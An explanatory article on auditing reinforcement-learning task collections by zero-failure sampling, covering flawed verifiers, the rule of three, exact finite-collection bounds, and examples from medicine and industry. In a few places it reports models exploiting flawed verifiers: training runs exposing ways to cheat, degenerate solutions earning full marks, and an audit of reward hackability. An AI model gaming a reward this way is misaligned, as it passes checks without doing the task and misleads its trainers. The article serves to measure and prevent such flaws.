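# Zero-failure sampling audits of reinforcement-learning tasks: how many clean tasks bound the flaw rate

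## Task collections, their flaws and the idea of a sampling audit

A zero-failure sampling audit is a way to judge a large collection of tasks by inspecting a small random sample. The auditor decides beforehand what counts as a defect, inspects each sampled task, and accepts the collection only if none is defective. Manufacturers have long judged batches of goods in this way. The tasks considered here are used for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model makes attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the score is wrong, the procedure strengthens the wrong behaviour, because it has no other measure of success.

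### What a task consists of and how its verifier errs

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing why AI agents fail. It defines an executable test by four parts: an environment in which the model acts, a written instruction, a checker that returns success or failure, and a reference solution. A reinforcement-learning task has much the same parts, but the checker is usually called the verifier. The verifier may be an ordinary program or another AI model, and its result sets the reward.

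In software engineering, the environment is typically a snapshot of a code repository, and the instruction is an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or missing feature. The verifier is a set of tests that the model cannot see. The model submits a patch (a change to the code) and receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that builders of these collections admit a task after checking only that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. This check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not whether every correct fix would earn it or whether some wrong fixes would too.

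A verifier can therefore reject correct work. One task, from the data-analysis library pandas, asks for a warning that a certain way of passing in data is being phased out. The issue does not give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact text the pandas developers chose. In one group of eight training attempts, all added a warning. The two that passed and earned the reward had reproduced the developers' sentence, while four others failed only this test.

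A verifier can also accept wrong work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing task whose verifier compares five aggregate counts but never checks which customer a transaction belongs to. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

A flaw is a defect that causes a task's verifier to make either error, and the flaw rate is the share of tasks in the collection with at least one flaw. A task with five bad tests therefore counts once, the same as a task with one.

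### Why auditors sample

The collections are large. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, and the subset that *R2E-Gym* (2025) used for training has 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories. Developers of large models now use far more tasks. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company gathered several million candidate tasks and filtered them to nearly one million for its final training run.

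Inspection is slow because flaws of this kind are rarely obvious. Someone has to compare the instruction with the tests and the surrounding code, think of a solution that the task's creators did not, and preferably run it. OpenAI used 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount that a year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks selected through this screening still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

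Language models make inspection cheaper, but not free. Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the cost of their SWE-Gym audit at $1.30 or more per task, excluding the agent runs of one of the two model families they used. At that price, inspecting every task in a collection the size of SWE-Gym costs roughly $3,000, which is affordable, and they did inspect nearly all of it. Inspecting a million tasks would cost at least $1.3 million. A collection may also change during the inspection. Reflection AI, for example, kept removing tasks from its pool as training runs exposed new ways to cheat the verifiers.

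Reflection AI applied automated checks at scale, with the stated aim of getting tasks that have "zero noise in their rewards". An audit is still needed after such a filter, because measuring how well it worked requires a more careful inspection than the filter itself, which is usually practical only for a sample of tasks.

### The zero-failure plan

In a zero-failure plan, the auditor first writes down what counts as a flaw and then fixes n, the number of tasks to inspect. The auditor draws n tasks at random and inspects them all by the same procedure, accepting the collection if every task passes and rejecting it otherwise.

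In random sampling, every task has the same chance of entering the sample, and nobody's judgment affects the draw. In practice, a random-number generator picks the tasks, and the auditor records its starting value, or seed, so that others can repeat the draw. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports the seed for a sample of 20 tasks from the R2E-Gym subset.

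A sample chosen for convenience can be badly misleading because flaws cluster. Zhang, Xu and colleagues grouped 512 SWE-Gym tasks by how often a small model solved them in eight attempts. They found tests that rejected correct fixes in 83% of the tasks the model never solved and 28% of those it sometimes solved. Both figures include tasks that were later repaired in the audit. An auditor might well choose the second group because it comes with successful attempts to read, and would then find a much lower flaw rate than that of the whole collection the model trains on.

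If an auditor draws n tasks at random and inspection finds no flaw in any of them, the sample is clean, but the collection may still contain flawed tasks that were not drawn. The auditor can therefore state only an upper bound, which is the largest flaw rate that the sample does not rule out. This bound depends on how likely a clean sample would be at a given flaw rate. If a quarter of all tasks in a very large collection were flawed, three tasks drawn at random would all be sound about two times in five, so a clean sample of three is weak evidence against a rate of a quarter. Twenty tasks would all be sound only about three times in a thousand, so a clean sample of that size is strong evidence against the same rate.

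At the customary 95% confidence level, the auditor rules out every flaw rate at which a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is the highest rate that remains. If the auditor applied this procedure to many random samples, the bound would be correct at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that a particular collection is sound.

### How common flaws are

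A plan that rejects a collection over a single flaw is useful only when flaws are rare. If half the tasks are flawed, almost any sample will contain a flaw, and the audit only confirms what checking a handful of tasks would have shown. So before any calculation, it helps to know whether flaws in real collections are anywhere near rare enough.

The most thorough evidence on a training collection is the SWE-Gym audit of November 2026. Zhang, Xu and colleagues removed duplicates and unusable tasks, which left 2,265 of the 2,438 tasks, and after further screening judged the tests of 2,001. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each rated every assertion (a single condition that a test checks) in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. The models received the issue, the test code, the reference fix and the relevant parts of the repository, but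 not how often anyone had solved the task.

When either model flagged an assertion that might reject a correct fix, coding agents built on both models wrote "witnesses", patches that follow the issue but depart from the reference fix in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on them. A task received an adverse verdict only if its tests rejected a witness and the model that produced the witness judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly those where the two models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

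Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both model families upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one family upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue does not require. Exact strings, unspecified interfaces and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had several causes.

The 55% depends partly on a language model's judgment. Running the code proves that the tests reject the witness, but a language model decided that the witness deserved to pass. Two of the researchers therefore examined 45 suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that for 33 of them neither the issue nor the repository settled what the test demanded. Among 30 assertions that the models had not flagged, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. Some verdicts are thus probably too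 harsh, but a re-check of tasks that the audit had cleared also found two more flaws. Counting only the verdicts that both families upheld gives 48%. In a separate project, PAIChecker, human annotators had marked 726 of 1,875 of the same tasks, or 39%, for tests or patches that go beyond the issue. The exact rate is debatable, but all three figures are far above any rate that could pass a zero-failure plan.

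These figures cover only the rejection of correct work. To measure how often tasks accept incorrect work, the same researchers took 512 tasks that had survived the audit and collected a small model's passing patches. They counted a patch as wrongly accepted only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something. This rule misses patches that are incomplete but break nothing. Even so, of the 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 224, or about half, had accepted a wrong one.

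Evidence from benchmarks, which measure models rather than train them, supports the same conclusion, though less uniformly. Benchmark verifiers work on the same principle. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested official verifiers on solutions whose correctness they had established separately, and counted a defect only when a solution they had run exposed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What the defect was |
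|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | gives full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | accepts a damaged result that violates the task |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 (4%) | accepts a damaged result that violates the task |

The table does not establish that the verifiers of the last two benchmarks are several times better. The researchers could test only 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the 70 TB-Science tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed to earn full marks in their set-up. Among testable tasks, the shares are 18% and 8%. The damage was also generic, such as multiplying the first number in a file by 1.1 or cutting off its last tenth. For Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, an AI auditor read each verifier's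 source code and targeted its weak points.

The standard of proof matters just as much. The count of 27 flawed tasks in Agents' Last Exam includes only those where a counterexample worked when run. The count rises to 62 of 82 if it includes tasks with suspected defects that survived an independent attempt at refutation but that nobody confirmed by running a counterexample.

Smaller audits give similar rates. In Rajan's sample from the R2E-Gym subset, 16 of the 20 tasks yielded a clear result, and 4 of those 16 accepted a deliberately wrong solution. Each task was tested with only one such solution, so this rate is more likely too low than too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark are broken.

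Some task collections have low error rates. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators blindly assessed 200 submissions, one intended as valid and one as invalid from each of 100 sampled tasks. Compared with their final judgments, the verifier wrongly accepted two submissions and wrongly rejected two, so at most four tasks were affected. A zero-failure plan might be realistic for a collection like this, although two submissions per task are a light test.

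### The definition sets the rate

Much of the spread in these numbers comes from differences in what auditors counted as a flaw. The clearest example is a small audit by Huang and colleagues, who manually checked a uniform random sample of 20 environments that ProbeAgent had generated for diagnosing agents. One environment (5%) had a hard error, in that the checker's expected answer was wrong. When they also counted ambiguity about the required output format, the number rose to six (30%). The format defects included checks that required an exact spacing between items or an exact order of fields that the instruction had never specified.

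Both counts are defensible. A checker that fails a correct answer over a missing space does reject correct work, so anyone concerned with the reward should probably include it. Someone who only wants to know whether the stored answers are right may leave it out. If the true flaw rate were 5%, roughly one in three random samples of twenty tasks would contain no flaw, and a zero-failure plan would accept the collection. At 30%, fewer than one sample in a thousand would be clean. An auditor who decides during the inspection whether spacing counts can therefore turn a near-certain rejection into a fair chance of acceptance on the same tasks. To prevent this, the auditor has to write down the definition before drawing the sample, with rulings on foreseeable borderline cases such as unstated formats, exact wording and behaviour that the instruction only implies.

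## The bound for a very large collection and the rule of three

To find the upper bound, the auditor needs the probability of a clean sample at any given flaw rate. If the collection is much larger than the sample, that probability has a simple formula that does not depend on the collection's size.

### From the chance of a clean sample to the bound

Suppose that a share p of the tasks is flawed. A task drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − p. In a very large collection, taking out one task hardly changes the share of flawed tasks among the rest, so every later draw has practically the same probability of giving a sound task. (In a small collection the share does shift, and the exact bound is somewhat lower.) The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance that all n tasks are sound is

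(1 − p)^n

If 5% of tasks are flawed, for example, a sample of 59 is clean 4.8% of the time. For a fixed n, the chance of a clean sample falls steadily as p rises. The upper bound is the p at which it has fallen to α, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = α

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact upper bound:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 100 clean tasks, the hundredth root of 0.05 is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%.

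An auditor planning an inspection starts from the other end, with a tolerable flaw rate p, and needs the smallest n whose clean sample would rule it out. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ α gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

The auditor rounds the result up to a whole task. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, use the same formula to plan small medical trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients given a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing, and researchers want to test an additional treatment that might protect them. At 90% confidence, seven patients with no hearing loss are enough to rule out a rate of 31%. Ruling out a rate that high takes very few cases, but the number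 needed grows quickly at the lower rates that matter in a good task collection.

| Tolerable flaw rate | Clean tasks needed at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same 299 tasks are enough for a collection of one million or ten million, because the bound depends on the number of tasks sampled. The share of the collection sampled has almost no effect as long as it is small.

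To rule out a flaw rate, an auditor needs a sample large enough to expect about three flawed tasks in it at that rate. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high therefore takes about ten times as many inspections. At $1.30 per task, the lowest cost that Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave for their SWE-Gym audit, ruling out 1% costs about $390 and ruling out 0.1% costs about $3,900.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the harm rate in tests where people or programs try to provoke harmful output from a model. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean trials, and ruling out 0.001% takes about 300,000. A task auditor would rarely go that far, because a flaw rate of 0.001% means ten flawed tasks in a collection of a million.

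### The rule of three

There is a shortcut for 95% confidence that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.9957, or nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p; at p = 0.01, for instance, it is −0.01005. With both approximations, the equation n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 becomes −np ≈ −3, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n sampled tasks are all clean, the flaw rate is at most about 3/n. The three is the expected number of flawed tasks in the sample if the true rate equals the bound. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) describe the rule similarly for drug reactions: after n patients without a reaction, three reactions among another n patients would still be quite possible.

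Other confidence levels change only the constant, −ln α, which is 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes about 50% more inspections.

Both approximations push the result upward, so the rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula. For 20 clean tasks it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. For 300 tasks it gives 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. The rule is a poor guide only for very small samples. For five tasks it gives 60% when the exact bound is 45%, and for two tasks it gives an impossible 150%. Browne, in a published comment on *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, found by trial that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upward. For 20 tasks it gives 13.8%. Beyond n = 3, however, Browne's version slightly understates the bound, which 3/n never does. The exact formula avoids both errors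 and needs only a calculator.

### Where the rule came from

The rule developed in medicine, where a new treatment often has a short record with no adverse events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes the rule's origin as unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, when Rümke wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about what a report of no observed side effects implies. Two articles from 1981 also preceded the best-known one. Louis discussed confidence intervals after zero successes and, as Carter and Woolson recount, warned that a diagnostic test with no missed cases so far can cause unreasonable optimism. Lewis asked how many patients a drug's makers need to follow once it is on sale.

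Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in 1983 with an article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Some later work, such as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credits them with proposing it first, but the earlier publications make that doubtful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make tissue visible, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse.

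In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the report. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on a single such series. They advised using 3/n for samples of more than 30.

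Jovanovic and Levy re-examined the derivation in 1997 and added variants such as 3/(n + 1). These variants come from Bayesian statistics, where the analyst starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible. For the 167 patients, 3/(n + 1) gives a bound of 1.79% instead of 1.80%, which makes no practical difference.

The rule now appears in AI evaluation. Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that request harmful content. If a model answers all 520 without harmful output, the harm rate on such prompts is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this figure rather than report only that they observed no harm.

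### The industrial standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (E2334, 2009) gives manufacturers the same calculation for samples in which inspection finds nothing wrong. ASTM, an international standards organisation, first approved the standard in 2003 and last reapproved it in 2018.

One of its examples is a zero-failure plan. A moulding machine makes plastic car parts and occasionally produces an incomplete one. Each day an inspector checks 400 parts and accepts the day's production if all 400 are complete. At 90% confidence, the share of incomplete parts is then at most 0.57%.

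The standard uses the binomial formula derived above when the items come from a continuing process or a very large population. For a batch of known size, it bounds the number of defective items with a formula that accounts for the batch size. For materials that do not come in separate pieces, such as a roll of paper, it bounds the number of blemishes per unit of area. This third method also suits separate items if one item can have several defects and the inspector wants to count them all. A task audit needs one of the first two formulas, because the flaw rate is the share of tasks that are flawed, however many bad tests each task has. A team that wanted to bound the number of bad tests per thousand tasks would need the third method.

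An auditor can also use the standard to find the confidence that a given sample supports. Suppose all 100 sampled tasks are clean and the auditor wants to claim a flaw rate of at most 1%. The confidence in that claim is 1 − 0.99^100, or only 63%.

E2334 does not set a tolerable defect rate, and it leaves the vocabulary of accepting and rejecting batches to a separate ASTM standard. An auditor who follows it will calculate the bound correctly, but the bound may still be far too high for the purpose. The standard also calls for a sample that is at least approximately random, and it corrects for inspection errors only if the inspector has a good numerical estimate of their rate.

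### What "95% confident" asserts

After 300 clean tasks, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the flaw rate is at most 0.99%. Under ASTM's formal definition, the 95% describes the procedure, and a bound, once calculated, either holds or does not. A later passage of the same standard loosely equates confidence with the probability that the unknown rate lies below the bound. That reading is wrong for this method, because the flaw rate of a particular collection is fixed and only the choice of tasks is random.

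Whatever the true flaw rate is, the auditor's chance of making a false claim is at most 5%. If the rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 is clean 22% of the time, and the auditor's claim is then true. At 1%, just above the bound, the claim would be false, but the auditor makes it only if the sample is clean, which happens 4.9% of the time. At 2% the claim would also be false, and the sample is clean only about twice in a thousand audits. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, proves that the 5% limit holds for samples with any number of failures. The guarantee is often better than 95%, because the procedure never produces a false claim when the true rate is below the zero-failure bound.

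The 5% is a share of all audits, including those that end in rejection. Among accepted collections, the share with a false bound can be much higher. If a supplier's collections all have a flaw rate of 2%, and an auditor inspects 300 tasks from each of 1,000 collections, about two will pass, and the bound will be false for both.

The auditor also chooses the confidence level, and a bound is hard to interpret without it. The same 300 clean tasks support a bound of 0.76% at 90% confidence, 0.99% at 95% and 1.52% at 99%. Scholz describes a more extreme case, in which some analysts who see no failures in n trials pretend that the next trial will be a failure and estimate the rate as 1/(n + 1). For 300 tasks that is 0.33%. As an upper bound, this estimate has a confidence of only about 63%, although it looks cautious because it is above zero.

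### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The bound 3/n is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate lies above it. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Scholz builds such an interval from two one-sided bounds, each with half the total risk. When the sample contains no flaws, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Since ln 0.025 is −3.69, the upper end is about 3.7/n. For 300 clean tasks, it is 1.22%, compared with the one-sided bound of 0.99%. Lowering it to 1% takes 368 clean tasks, compared with 299 for the one-sided bound.

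People often confuse one-sided and two-sided bounds. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a hospital study from 2026, uses 3/n but labels it the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, when it is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

A one-sided bound suits a zero-failure audit because the auditor only wants to know how high the flaw rate could be. But the auditor has to choose it before seeing the result, because switching from a two-sided interval to a one-sided bound only when no failures appear lets the errors at the two ends add up to more than 5% for some true rates. StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, treated a count of zero as a special case for a time but returned to its original method in 2007.

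### What the calculation assumes

The bound applies only to the tasks from which the auditor drew at random. If all 300 sampled tasks come from the Python part of a mixed collection, they bound the flaw rate of that part only. Kaur likewise notes that a clean safety test on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate among the different prompts users send, unless there is some reason to think the two sets have similar harm rates.

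Multiplying the probabilities also requires independent draws. Drawing tasks one by one at random from a very large collection ensures this, even if some tasks share code. The draws are no longer independent if the auditor picks 30 repositories and inspects ten tasks from each, since tasks from one repository may well share a flaw.

A related mistake is to count the wrong unit. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four problematic cases among 328 prompts, although the testers had scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Prompts and responses have different failure rates, and the published numbers give only the rate for prompts. Similarly, an auditor who studies eight attempts at each of 50 tasks has inspected 50 tasks, not 400. If all 50 are clean, the bound is 5.8%, whereas using 400 in the formula would wrongly give 0.75%.

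The formula also assumes that inspection finds every flaw in the sampled tasks. If inspection misses some, the probability of a clean sample is higher than (1 − p)^n and the calculated bound is too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects whenever a trial reports none.

The auditor should fix n in advance. Stopping early still gives a valid bound if every task so far was clean and the auditor calculates the bound from the number actually inspected. Someone who planned 299 inspections and stops after 150 clean ones can claim a flaw rate of at most 1.98%, not 1%. In a simulation on the blog Decision Science News that stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all the bounds were above the true rate. The bound is not valid, however, if the auditor is free to discard a bad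 result. At a true flaw rate of 1%, about one in twenty samples of 299 tasks is clean, so an auditor who draws a fresh sample after every failure will eventually get a clean one. Recording n and the random seed before the first inspection makes such selection easier to detect.

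## Exact bounds for a collection of known size

An auditor usually knows how many tasks are in the collection and never inspects the same task twice. The binomial formula, (1 − p)^n, doesn't account for either fact. Each clean task inspected leaves the same number of flawed tasks among fewer remaining ones, so the next draw is more likely to find a flaw. The exact bound is therefore lower than the binomial one. The difference is slight if the sample is a small part of the collection and large if the sample covers most of it.

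### The probability of a clean sample

Take a collection of N = 10 tasks, of which D = 2 are flawed, and a sample of n = 4. The first task drawn is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the nine remaining tasks are sound, so the second is sound with probability 7/9. The third and fourth follow in the same way, and the chance that all four are sound is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3

The binomial formula keeps the probability at 8/10 for every draw and gives 0.8^4, or 41%.

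Counting the possible samples leads to the same answer. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(10, 4) = 210 possible samples of four tasks, and C(8, 4) = 70 of them avoid both flawed tasks, which is again one third. For any collection, the chance of a clean sample is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

This is the zero-failure case of the hypergeometric distribution. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) uses this kind of counting to derive the distribution for any number of positive items in a sample drawn without replacement.

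We can also calculate this probability by fixing the sample and treating the positions of the flawed tasks as random. With four tasks inspected, six are uninspected. The first flawed task is among those six with probability 6/10, and if so, the second is among the remaining five with probability 5/9. The product is again one third. Aslam, Popa and Rivest use this method in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* to plan recounts of election precincts. It is convenient because the product has D factors instead of n, and D is often small. For a single flawed task, the chance of missing it is the share of the collection that the auditor has not inspected.

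### From a clean sample to a bound on D

The auditor does not know D, the number of flawed tasks in the collection, so the calculation tests each possible value. Suppose the auditor randomly samples four tasks from a collection of ten and all four are clean. The chance of this result is 60% if the collection has one flawed task, 33% if it has two, 17% if three, 7.1% if four and 2.4% if five. The chance first falls below 5% at five, so the auditor rules out five or more flawed tasks. The upper bound is therefore four flawed tasks, a flaw rate of 40%, compared with a binomial bound of 53% for four clean tasks.

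The method is the same for realistic sizes, although it needs a spreadsheet. If 100 tasks out of 1,000 are clean, the chance of such a sample is 5.01% at D = 28 and 4.5% at D = 29, so the upper bound is 28 flawed tasks, or 2.8%. Aslam and colleagues also give a formula that avoids the search:

D ≈ (1 − α^(1/n)) × (N − (n − 1)/2)

The auditor rounds the result down, so 28.05 becomes 28, which is the exact answer here. Any error in the formula is upward, so it never makes a collection look better than the exact bound does.

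If any flaws remain, they are all in tasks that nobody inspected, so the flaw rate rises if the inspected tasks leave the collection, for instance because the auditor keeps them for testing. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, a study of nuclear weapons testing at Sandia National Laboratories, notes this effect for weapons that never return to the stockpile. In the example above, 28 flawed tasks would be 2.8% of the original 1,000 but 3.1% of the 900 left.

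### How many tasks to inspect

To plan an audit, the auditor picks the number of flawed tasks to rule out and looks for the smallest sample that does it. In the product that follows the flaws, the factors are 1 − n/N, 1 − n/(N − 1) and so on, down to 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Replacing all the denominators with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, makes the D factors equal. Setting the product to α and solving for n gives

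n ≈ (1 − α^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

rounded up to a whole task. Averaging the denominators can only raise the product, so the resulting sample is never too small. Aslam and colleagues proved that it is at most three tasks too large at any confidence level up to 99.75%. In their tests on collections of up to 10,000 objects, at confidence levels up to 99%, it was never more than one too large.

A rougher version leaves out the correction and uses N itself. Leech, in *Calculation of Hypergeometric Sample Sizes*, found it accurate enough for many purposes while working out how much of a batch of foot-and-mouth vaccine to test for live virus. For ten flawed tasks in 1,000, it gives 259 inspections, compared with 258 from the corrected formula.

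The table gives the exact sample that rules out a flaw rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

| Tasks in the collection | Flawed tasks at 1% | Clean tasks needed | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 290 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | – | 299 | – |

In the first row, the chance of missing the one flawed task is exactly 5%. An auditor who wants it below 5% needs to inspect 96 tasks.

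The last column shows why a fixed percentage is a bad way to set the size of an audit. If an audit inspects 1% of 1,000 tasks and finds all ten clean, the upper bound is still 257 flawed tasks, or 25.7%. For a million tasks, 1% is 10,000 inspections, and if all are clean the upper bound is 0.03%. Aslam and colleagues make the same objection to election laws that require a recount of a fixed percentage of precincts, such as 1%.

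Choosing tasks more cleverly than at random can reduce the number an auditor must check by only a constant factor. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that select documents for review and ask how many discarded documents someone must read to show that few of them are relevant. They prove that ruling out m missed documents takes a number of readings on the order of the discarded pool's size divided by m, even if the auditor chooses each document based on the earlier ones. Simple random sampling achieves this, up to a constant factor. An auditor can improve on this order only by assuming something about where the flaws are, and the bound then depends on that assumption.

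### Flaws come in whole numbers

A collection of 100 tasks cannot have a flaw rate of 1.5%, because the number of flawed tasks must be a whole number. In small collections, this restriction changes the required sample size considerably. To rule out a rate of 1% or more in 100 tasks, the auditor has to rule out even a single flaw, which takes 95 inspections. In 101 tasks, one flaw is a rate of 0.99%, just under the limit, so the auditor only has to rule out two or more flaws, and 79 inspections are enough. The sample size also falls, from 258 to 238, when the collection grows from 1,000 to 1,001 tasks.

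Software often accepts a fractional number of flaws, which can hide the problem. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes a case from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where inspectors verify containers of nuclear material. A 3% defect rate among 78 containers works out to 2.34 defects, and putting that number directly into the formula gives a sample of 56. Wendelberger instead assumes that 66% of such inventories have two defects and 34% have three, which gives a sample of 58.

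The mixture gives sample sizes that change smoothly with the size of the inventory, but any actual inventory has a whole number of defects. If 2 of the 78 containers are defective, a sample of 58 misses both 6.3% of the time, which is more than the plan allows. If 3 are defective, it misses them all only 1.5% of the time. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing a whole number of defects to rule out. Ruling out three or more takes 49 inspections, and ruling out two or more takes 61. At most two defects in 78 means a rate of at most 2.6%, so 49 inspections are enough to claim that the rate is below 3%.

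The wording of the claim matters for the same reason. Darby compares two methods that Sandia had used to find the sample that gives 90% confidence in 95% reliability. For 100 weapons, one method requires 37 clean tests and the other 32. At that confidence, 37 clean tests rule out five defective weapons, which supports the claim that fewer than 5% are defective. Thirty-two rule out six, which supports the claim that at most 5% are. Darby calls the smaller figure wrong because its method in effect adds one more defective weapon before calculating, but it is enough for the "at most" claim. For a million tasks the two claims are practically the same, but for 100 the stricter one takes five more inspections.

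### When the binomial formula is good enough

If the collection contains a flaw, every factor in the exact product after the first is smaller than the binomial's constant 1 − D/N. A clean sample is therefore less likely than under the binomial formula, which makes it stronger evidence of a low flaw rate. An auditor who uses the binomial formula anyway will err on the side of caution, either reporting a bound that is somewhat too high or inspecting a few more tasks than necessary.

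The formula for D implies that the exact bound is lower than the binomial bound, in relative terms, by roughly half the share of the collection inspected. Minitab's *Data considerations for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide to the company's statistical software, treats the binomial as correct if the collection is at least ten times as large as the sample. When it is exactly ten times as large, the binomial bound is about 5% too high in relative terms, for example 2.95% where the exact figure is 2.8%. For the 2,438 tasks of SWE-Gym, an exact plan to rule out a 1% flaw rate needs 274 inspections instead of 299, which saves about $33 at $1.30 per task.

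The error grows as the auditor inspects more of the collection. For 1,000 tasks, the bounds compare as follows, with the binomial bound rounded down to a whole task.

| Clean tasks inspected out of 1,000 | Exact bound on flawed tasks | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 29 |
| 300 | 8 | 9 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 |
| 900 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the auditor has inspected every task and found no flaws, so there are none if the inspection misses nothing. The binomial formula still allows two flawed tasks because it assumes an unlimited supply of tasks.

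Sampling most of the sources in a collection of tasks is not unusual, though sampling most of the tasks themselves may be rare. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines language-model tests whose questions come from a limited number of templates or code repositories. Its designs drew between 29% and 80% of the available repositories, and at such shares the correction for a finite collection noticeably changed the predicted precision. Such shares are usual for benchmarks with tens of sources instead of thousands.

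### The collection and its generator

The claim so far covers one fixed collection. A developer may instead want to know how often the process that made the tasks produces a flawed one. That process might be a language model that writes tasks on request and will write 100,000 more next month.

Suppose a generator has made 1,000 tasks and the auditor inspects all of them without finding a flaw. The upper bound on their flaw rate is then zero. But they are only a sample of what the generator can produce, so the binomial formula applies to the generator's flaw rate, however much of the existing collection the auditor has inspected. The formula gives a bound of 0.30%. At that rate, the next 100,000 tasks would contain about 300 flawed ones.

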